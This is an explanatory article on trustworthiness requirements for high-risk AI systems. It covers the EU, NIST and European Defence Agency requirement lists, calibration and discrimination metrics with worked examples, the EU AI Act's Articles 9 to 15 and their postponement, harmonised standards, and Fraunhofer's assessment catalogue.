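# Trustworthiness requirements for AI in high-risk uses: reliability, transparency and recognising uncertain predictions

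## What trustworthiness requirements ask for, and the measures they rely on

Trustworthiness requirements are conditions that laws, technical standards and test schemes place on AI systems whose mistakes could do serious damage. They cover systems that read medical scans, steer cars, rank job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who receives a public benefit. The wording varies, but nearly all of these documents require a system to work reliably, to be open enough for people to check it, and to stay under human control. Because no such system is right every time, much also depends on whether it can indicate which of its individual outputs may be wrong, so that a person can review them.

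### High-risk uses, and trust as against trustworthiness

A use counts as high-risk when an AI system's errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This depends on what the system is used for, not on its technique. An image classifier that looks for tumours can share most of its code with one that sorts holiday photographs, but its mistakes can be fatal. The European Union's AI Act makes high risk a legal category. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) outlines the rules: a high-risk system must pass an assessment before it reaches the market, its maker must monitor it in use, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment.

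One of Ferrario's examples is a system that sorts arriving emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, so the patient mix no longer resembles the data the system was built on. The maker repeatedly retrains the model overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation for each decision. Accuracy holds steady, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become circular and useless in conversations with families, and some stop trusting the system. The maker insists it is the same product as before.

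Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify it. People can trust a system that does not deserve it or withhold trust from one that does, so the clinicians' feelings do not settle who is right. Ferrario builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting people means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. On Ferrario's account, a system is trustworthy if it meets a set of commitments that fit its intended function, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability, with documents that state how far it will meet each one. The triage system has a problem on this account even at constant accuracy, because by then the maker had also promised usable explanations.

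### Three lists of requirements

Computer scientists wrote down such commitments well before current AI systems existed. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, goes back to a 1999 US National Academies report, *Trust in Cyberspace*, and Bill Gates's 2002 memo to Microsoft staff on "trustworthy computing". Over the next two decades, the field settled on reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical conduct.

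The list grew because machine-learned models differ from ordinary programs, which engineers can sometimes prove correct on every possible input. A machine-learned model works in probabilities, and its makers intend it only for certain kinds of data, so a proof covering all conceivable data would be the wrong goal. Wing also warns that some of the desired properties, including transparency, may never get a formal definition.

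In Europe the standard reference is the list that the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel advising the European Commission, presented in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page sets out its seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
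6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Most of what an engineer would test falls under technical robustness and safety. A system should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, and have a fallback plan. Transparency requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. The requirements set no numerical thresholds. A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020.

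The American counterpart is a voluntary risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be "valid and reliable", meaning that it does its intended job dependably, and it should not endanger anyone. It should withstand attacks and recover from mishaps, protect privacy, and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. It should be accountable and transparent, which NIST counts as one characteristic, and it should be possible to explain how and why it reached an output. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six. It takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which describes it as the ability to "perform as required, without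 failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The conditions matter because a system can be reliable on one hospital's scanner and unreliable on another's.

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It acknowledges that the characteristics of trustworthiness can conflict. For instance, protecting privacy when data are sparse may reduce accuracy. NIST also does not let strength in one characteristic make up for weakness in another, because trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

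The framework is changing. According to the current page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction affects the fairness characteristic far more than reliability. According to the framework's overview page, NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

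*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper, lists 45 properties in an annex, each with a definition and, where the working group had one, a metric. The agency notes in the main paper that the AI Act explicitly excludes military uses, so the annex is guidance and not a way of complying with that law. The properties include reliability and transparency, but also sovereignty, reusability and hardware capacity. For many of them the metric is given as "None", including predictability, which the group defines as the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output. The definition of robustness is too strict, because it requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which no machine can do. NIST's wording is "under a variety of circumstances".

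Eight properties recur across the three lists, though not always under their own names.

| Property | Expert Group, from the European Commission | NIST | Annex of the European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | The base characteristic, with validity | Own entry, with five tests |
| Robustness | Part of technical robustness and safety | Part of valid and reliable | Own entry |
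| Transparency | Own requirement | Paired with accountability; explainability separate | Own entry; explainability and interpretability separate |
| Human oversight | Own requirement | No heading; human intervention appears under reliability and safety | Controllability and governability |
| Fairness | Own requirement | Own characteristic | No entry; bias and data balance instead |
| Privacy | Own requirement | Own characteristic | No entry; touched on under confidentiality and transparency |
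| Security | Part of technical robustness and safety | Own characteristic, with resilience | Confidentiality, data integrity and availability |
| Accountability | Own requirement | Paired with transparency | Own entry |

The research literature lists much the same requirements. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 183 publications and groups them under six requirements: human agency and oversight, fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the documents borrow from one another. The paper takes much of its account of human agency from the Expert Group, and the defence white paper adopts the Expert Group's seven requirements in its chapter on human factors. Still, a hospital or ministry buying an AI system will find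 these requirements in almost every list. The lists differ more in whether they include a test for a requirement than in which requirements they name.

### Five tests of reliability

The defence annex does supply tests for reliability. They come from *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarises work it funded at a Stanford laboratory. CSET's example is a model that recognises tumours in medical images.

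The simplest test measures accuracy on images from the same sensor that supplied the training data. Another uses slightly different images, from other hospitals or other manufacturers' sensors. A third uses images of a type of tumour that was absent from training, and the model should flag these images as unfamiliar instead of guessing. The calibration test compares the model's predicted probabilities with what doctors later find. Among images that the model gives less than a 1% chance of containing a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one. In the last test, the testers alter images to fool the model.

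The Stanford group ran these tests on more than 500 models, across animal recognition, cancer classification and the reading of satellite images. Almost every change to the training improved one measure but did little for the others. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped with data that differed a little from the familiar kind, but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to spot wholly unfamiliar data. The main exception was starting from a model that had already learned a related task, which raised the group's combined score by over 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

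All of these were image models in a laboratory, and the pattern may not hold for every kind of system. Still, it is evidence against using accuracy as a substitute for measuring other properties. Checking whether a system's confidence is well founded requires measuring that confidence directly.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own output being correct. Calibration is agreement between that number and the results: of the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. In the terms of CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a model is over-confident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and under-confident if it is right more often. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. (The word has nothing to do here with unfair treatment.)

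*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups calibration and discrimination under predictability, the property for which the defence annex lists no metric. The paper draws on how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear reactors for the principle that "systems should know what they do not know". It quantifies this principle with three measures.

The expected calibration error (ECE) covers calibration alone. The tester sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

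ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of predictions in a group, N is the total number of predictions, a is the share of the group's predictions that were correct, and c is the group's mean confidence. A perfect score is zero.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In medicine, the AUROC more often measures how well a risk score separates patients who have a disease from those who do not, which doesn't show whether a system can pick out its own errors.

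The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty for stating c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. Bluffing therefore costs points, in either direction. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that higher figures are better throughout.)

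### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of those are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of those are correct. The 0.6 group is perfectly calibrated, while the 0.9 group is over-confident by 0.1. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a prediction made at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 0.6 confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 41, and dividing by the 200 predictions gives a score of 0.205. The 20 wrong predictions at 0.9 confidence account for 16.2 of the 41 points.

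The 140 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones make 8,400 possible pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 3,200 of them, the wrong one does in 1,200, and the other 4,000 are ties. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62. The treatment of ties matters a good deal with so few confidence levels. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives ties no credit and would give 0.38 here.

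A system could instead report 0.7 every time and be right on 140 of the 200 predictions. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is zero, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. If a hospital had enough staff to recheck half of the cases, with the first system it would recheck the 100 predictions at 0.6 and find 40 of the 60 errors. With the constant system, it would have to choose at random and would find about 30.

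| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 (the first system, corrected) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

A buyer who looked only at the ECE would pick the constant system over the first one. The Brier score ranks them correctly, but only by a small margin. The bottom row shows the effect of an engineer relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 after seeing the results. The calibration error disappears, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the cases has not changed. Poor calibration is often easy to repair like this, given enough past cases with known outcomes. Relabelling cannot repair poor discrimination, because the system has to find some further sign that tells its good predictions from its bad ones. The Princeton University researchers therefore insist in their own summary on measuring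 calibration and discrimination independently.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A confidence of 0.6 can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a scan may be so blurred that experienced radiologists disagree about it, and more training images would not resolve that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the tumour type that never appeared in training, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. The border between them depends on what data people can collect, since a second, better scan might settle the blurred case, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ.

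Missing knowledge is the more dangerous of the two, because the reported confidence may not reflect it. A classifier that can choose only between two types of tumour has to divide its probability between them, so it may well report 0.95 for one of them when given an image of a third type. The ECE, the AUROC and the Brier score will not reveal this problem unless the test set includes such cases, and a test set that resembles the training data does not include them.

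One partial remedy is to report how uncertain the probability itself is. *Requirement 5*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, gives an example for the tools that courts use to predict reoffending. A simple tool might report a 35% chance of reoffending, while a more informative one would add that the person's chance is 80% likely to lie between 20% and 50%. Developers get this range by rebuilding the prediction from many resampled versions of the training data and measuring how much the results vary. A wide range is a sign of thin evidence. But the range is still relative to the training data, as the Partnership on AI points out, and resampling cannot recover information missing from the original records.

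## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns several of the Expert Group's requirements into legal duties. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. None mentions calibration, confidence or any other measure of a system's uncertainty, though several are broad enough to include one. In July 2026 the EU postponed these articles until December 2027 at the earliest.

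Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. If a software company sells a tool that scores job applications and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist, that company is the provider and each employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

### Two routes to high-risk status

One rule in Article 6 is that an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass a check by an outside body under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover medical devices, so software that looks for tumours in scans can be high-risk.

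Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which Annex I puts in a separate group. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors "in due course", according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The regulation also moved machinery into this group and narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

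The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The entry on credit covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes fraud detection, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Essential Services Spotlight*. Another entry covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits.

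Under Article 6, a system on this list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This applies if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

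The hiring tool would still be classed as high-risk. The European Commission gives a very similar example of a system that searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, which it classes as high-risk because the system materially influences who gets considered. Classifying harder cases will have to wait for final guidance. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft until 23 June, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

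### Articles 9 to 12: risks, data, documents and logs

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data from actual use. It must remove risks through design where it can, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk left over must be "acceptable", a term the article does not define.

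Before the hiring tool goes on sale, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider might decide that the tool may reject no more than 5% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would have interviewed. The provider would choose this limit itself, but setting it before testing prevents the company from picking a limit to suit the results.

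Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting of the intended use, so CVs from one country may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in another. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

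A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. Checking for this may require data about applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The July amendments moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it beyond providers of high-risk systems. A company may use the sensitive data only if other data would be inadequate for the purpose, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected.

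Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities check the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, its expected output quality, the tests, and reports signed and dated by the responsible people. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The hiring tool's provider would have to justify measuring agreement with past recruiters instead of, say, how well the people hired did their jobs. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

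Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records should help people recognise dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have to decide which events are relevant.

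*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) criticises the usual approach of logging inputs, outputs and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from the way people and systems work together, for example from confusion about who is responsible for what. Such a log might show that a hiring tool ranked an applicant 340th and that a recruiter rejected her, but not whether the recruiter ever opened her application.

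### Article 13: the instructions for use

A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 13 therefore requires the provider to supply instructions that include at least the following. The right-hand column gives examples for the hiring tool.

| Required information | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | The software company's address |
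| Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for office jobs |
| Tested and expected accuracy, with its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Agreement with experienced recruiters, and a warning that it falls for scanned CVs |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Using the scores to decide which current staff to dismiss |
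| Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | A display of the CV passages that raised the score |
| When appropriate, performance for specific people or groups | Accuracy for applicants over 50 |
| When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets | Accepted languages and file types |
| Where applicable, information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | The meaning of a score of 72 |
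| Any changes that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | Yearly retraining |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | How to override a ranking |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | The update schedule |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | Where the employer finds the records |

The Act requires accuracy figures, but it requires a breakdown by group only "when appropriate". The figures describe the tool's performance over many applicants, so an employer can learn that its results match recruiters' judgements for 90% of applicants but not which applicants are likely to be among the other 10%.

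### Article 14: the people who oversee the system

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under its fourth paragraph, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

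- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on its output
- interpret its output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
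- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

The second item is unusual for a law because it concerns the recruiter's state of mind but places the duty on the software company. A provider could print a warning about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had done its part. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the emphasis on providers neglects causes such as the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. Experiments on people who receive such warnings are a better guide to the warnings' effect than the legal text.

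The right to override also has a practical limit. Suppose an employer gets 2,000 applications and its recruiters have time to read only 200 closely. The recruiters may reverse any ranking, but they need some idea of which rankings are doubtful to use that power well. Article 14 does not require the tool to flag doubtful rankings.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it sets no figures. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

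The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because both verbs are "may", there is no general duty to have a fail-safe plan. For the hiring tool, such a plan could be to send any application the software cannot read properly to a recruiter, without a score.

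Some systems keep learning after release. If the hiring tool retrains on shortlists it helped produce, it can learn to repeat its early mistakes. The provider must remove the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. The security rules cover attempts to corrupt the training data. They also cover inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a CV containing flattering text that the software can read but people can't see.

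### The case for uncertainty estimation

Articles 9 to 15 do not name uncertainty estimation. The closest phrase is "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9, which refers to pass marks for a test of the whole system. It does not require the system to attach a probability to each output, or to abstain when the probability is low.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that uncertainty estimation would nevertheless help providers to meet all seven articles. They write mainly about general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, but much of the argument carries over to a hiring tool. One of the methods they describe is the ensemble. The provider trains several models, typically five, on the same data from different random starting points, and combines their predictions. With M models and predictions m₁ to m_M, the mean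 and variance are:

μ = (1/M) × Σ mᵢ

σ² = (1/M) × Σ (mᵢ − μ)²

The user gets the mean as the prediction, and a large variance is a warning sign. Suppose five models score one applicant at 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and another at 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Both applicants have a mean of 0.70, but the variance is 0.0002 for the first and 0.045 for the second, over 200 times as large. A recruiter who sees only the mean would treat the two alike, even though the second applicant's score depends heavily on which model produces it.

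Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that takes less computation to train. It runs one model 10 to 50 times on the same input, with a different random selection of the model's internal units switched off each time. The variance of the answers again indicates uncertainty. Neither method's variance is the probability that an answer is right, so a provider that wanted to state that probability would still have to check it against past cases.

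The argument fits Articles 13 and 14 best. Recruiters need to interpret the scores and decide when to disregard them, and a note that the models disagree about an applicant helps with both. But a provider could comply in other ways, such as by explaining each score, because Article 14 does not prescribe particular interpretation tools.

It also fits Article 9 reasonably well. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova point out that providers should always treat wrong predictions as a foreseeable risk, and referring doubtful cases to a person is a sensible way to control that risk. They propose that providers document the method and report its calibration errors under Article 11, and log the confidence of each prediction under Article 12, so that an auditor could later check whether low-confidence rankings had been worse. Both proposals are useful, but the wording of the articles does not require either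 one for a provider that has chosen not to estimate uncertainty.

The case for uncertainty estimation is weakest for Articles 10 and 15. High uncertainty can draw attention to ambiguous labels or to kinds of applicant missing from the training data, but someone still has to correct the data. Five models trained on a prejudiced employer's decisions may all agree and still be unfair. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova concede that uncertainty estimation does not directly address bias and that its quality is not guaranteed when the data shift. Under Article 15, marking an output as doubtful does not make it more accurate, and it improves robustness only if it leads to a sensible response, such as a person taking over.

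The paper's claim to have "demonstrated" a practical solution for compliance is too strong. It does not test the method on a high-risk system, and its graph of quality against computing cost uses synthetic results. Its legal argument is plausible, but only testing can show whether uncertainty estimates catch enough errors.

The "dilemma" in their title concerns the computing used in training. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, with extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training five models instead of one as a safety measure could push a developer over that threshold and bring more regulation. This is a problem for the largest models, but training a hiring tool would normally take far fewer operations. It also matters less for methods that do most of their extra computing when the model is in use, because the threshold counts only training.

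### Harmonised standards

Whether providers estimate uncertainty may depend more on the technical standards that accompany the Act than on its articles. A harmonised standard is a specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Following it is voluntary, but doing so gives a presumption of conformity. If the provider of the hiring tool follows the standard, authorities must presume that the tool meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

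A published standard creates this presumption only after the European Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the subject. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, was not sufficient for quality management because its aims and definitions do not match the Act's.

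The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have since published a replacement, EN 18286. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the company's procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and monitoring, but does not specify how accurate the hiring tool has to be.

The standards closer to Articles 9 to 15 are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), with the number prEN 18228, went out to member bodies for comment in May 2026 (the letters "prEN" mark a draft). The requirements for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness belong to a series called prEN 18229, whose numbering has changed in a confusing way:

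- **Part 1** originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to an older catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) draft, which went out for comment in May, covers only logging.
- **Part 2** dealt with accuracy and robustness in the original plan. It is the part most relevant to uncertainty estimation, since a standard on accuracy could specify how to measure calibration.
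- **Part 3** was still called "Transparency and human oversight" in ISS's March 2026 entry. By August its title was just "Human oversight", in the draft that the German standards institute published as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German consultation ran until 7 October.

The change to Part 3 suggests that transparency has moved to its own part, so readers of older guidance should identify standards by subject rather than part number.

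### The new timetable

Slow progress on standards is one of the main reasons the European Union has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. Regulation 2026/1744, which sets the new dates, also cites delays in setting up national authorities. It was adopted on 8 July 2026, published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Systems on the Annex III list, including tools for hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028.

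If the provider lawfully puts the hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. Applicants could therefore face an unchanged tool for years without the protection of Articles 9 to 15.

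### The dispute over "appropriate" accuracy

Lawyers and computer scientists have criticised Article 15 for its vagueness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in its rules on robustness and cybersecurity. Words such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" let companies decide how much error is tolerable, even though they have an interest in the decision. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, also assess their own compliance. Of the listed systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor.

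An accuracy figure also does not determine what happens to any one person. Suppose two hiring models each make the right decision on 900 out of 1,000 applicants. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 100 people, but disagree about 200 if their mistakes don't overlap. The provider could sell either model with a declared accuracy of 90%, and its choice would decide the outcome for those 200 applicants.

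Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun found that models of nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions about whether the same offenders would commit new crimes. An ensemble can reveal some of this disagreement, as with the applicant whose scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. Article 15 does not require providers to check for such disagreement.

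The main reply to the critics is that a law covering every sector has to let thresholds vary with context. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe the Act as a framework that relies on later standards, and note that the accuracy a system needs depends on how much error its task can tolerate. A single accuracy threshold would work badly. If one patient in 100 has cancer, software that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every cancer, while a hiring tool with 90% accuracy might outperform many recruiters.

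This is a good reason not to write figures into the Act, but it does not justify failing to specify what to measure. Lawmakers could require providers to report calibration, or disagreement among equally accurate models, and let each sector set the acceptable level. The standards may yet require this, but until they do, a provider can comply with Article 15 by declaring respectable average performance.

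Other legislatures have also avoided general accuracy thresholds. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk rules. Its requirements for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending include risk management, explanations and human supervision. The narrower AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 requires developers and users of systems that make important decisions about people to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its effective date in 2025.

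## The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue: turning requirements into tests

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure it or what result would be good enough. An assessor needs to know both before testing a system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence: AI Assessment Catalog* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sets out a procedure for deciding them. Most of its authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research near Bonn. They published it in German in July 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, and in English in January 2023. Developers can use it to document their own systems, and outside assessors to plan an examination.

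### How the procedure works

The catalogue adapts the Expert Group's seven requirements into six dimensions of trustworthiness: reliability, transparency, fairness, data protection, safety and security, and human autonomy and control. It divides these into 19 risk areas. Data protection, for instance, has separate areas for personal data, business secrets and changes over time.

Work on each dimension starts with an estimate of the damage that a failure could do, which gives a low, medium or high need for protection. If the need is low, the assessor can skip the dimension. A program that predicts when factory machines will break down needs no fairness assessment, because it makes no decisions about people. Otherwise, the developer goes through the same steps for every risk area:

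1. Analyse what could go wrong in this particular use, how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
2. Set objectives that define how much risk may remain.
3. Choose criteria. Wherever possible, these should be metrics with target intervals, meaning ranges in which the results must fall.
4. Take measures and document them, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.
5. Compare the results with the criteria and record every shortfall.

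Every criterion and measure has a code. RE-R-UE-CR-01, for example, is the first criterion (CR) in the uncertainty-estimation risk area (R-UE) of the reliability dimension (RE). A label beside each code shows whether the criterion or measure calls for documentation, a test, a process for staff to follow, or a combination of these.

A system can miss a target and still pass. In a summary of each dimension, the assessor considers any shortfalls and classes the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The assessor then weighs the dimensions against one another in a final assessment, because fixing one problem can cause another. For instance, publishing more details of a model makes it more transparent but can also help attackers. The outcome is a reasoned judgment, not a score, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same system.

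An assessor may check only whether the developer's documents are plausible, complete and appropriate, or may run independent tests, which give greater assurance. If the assessor only reads the documents, the assessment relies on results reported by the developer, using targets, metrics and test data the developer chose.

### Why there are no universal thresholds

The catalogue lists dozens of metrics but sets no pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote it for every kind of machine-learning application, so any fixed threshold would be too lax for some and too strict for others. A program that suggests how to complete a handwritten word can make mistakes that would be intolerable in one that verifies signatures on contracts.

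Minimum scores can be set for a single task. For machine translation, the catalogue cites a German standardisation roadmap that recommends at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures similarity to a human translation. These scores can't be used to test software for a different task, such as reading scans.

The drawback is that two companies could sell nearly identical products, set different targets and both pass. The catalogue guards against this mainly by requiring developers to justify each target in view of the possible damage. Agreed target figures for each sector would be a stronger safeguard, and the procedure allows them.

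Reliability is the only dimension that can never have a low need for protection. A low need would mean that wrong outputs do almost no damage, not even to the company's earnings or reputation. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that a program producing random outputs would then do just as well, and there would be no point in assessing the system. Assessing the other dimensions also makes sense only if the system works at a basic level. The need for protection in the reliability dimension is medium if an error can at worst cause moderate financial damage, as with a poor route planner. It is high if an error can injure people or cause major losses, as with pedestrian detection or automated lending. In both cases, the developer has to address all five risk areas of reliability, including the one on uncertainty.

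### The five risk areas of reliability

Testing starts with the application domain, the range of inputs that the system should process correctly. For standard cases, which are ordinary inputs within that range, the developer must show that the test data cover the range and that performance on unseen data reaches the target. A simple way to check coverage is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and look for empty cells. For a machine that sorts apples, testers would try every combination of colour, variety and size. Testers also have to search for hidden weaknesses. In one of the catalogue's examples, an image classifier recognised ships mainly by the wave pattern on the water, so its developers retrained it on more varied waves.

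Robustness concerns noisy or distorted inputs that the system should still handle, such as a picture of a partly hidden pedestrian. The developer has to state how much disturbance the system must tolerate, set a target for each kind of disturbance and test whether the system meets it. The tests should include disturbances that were not used in training, since a model trained on images rotated by 90° may fail at 45°.

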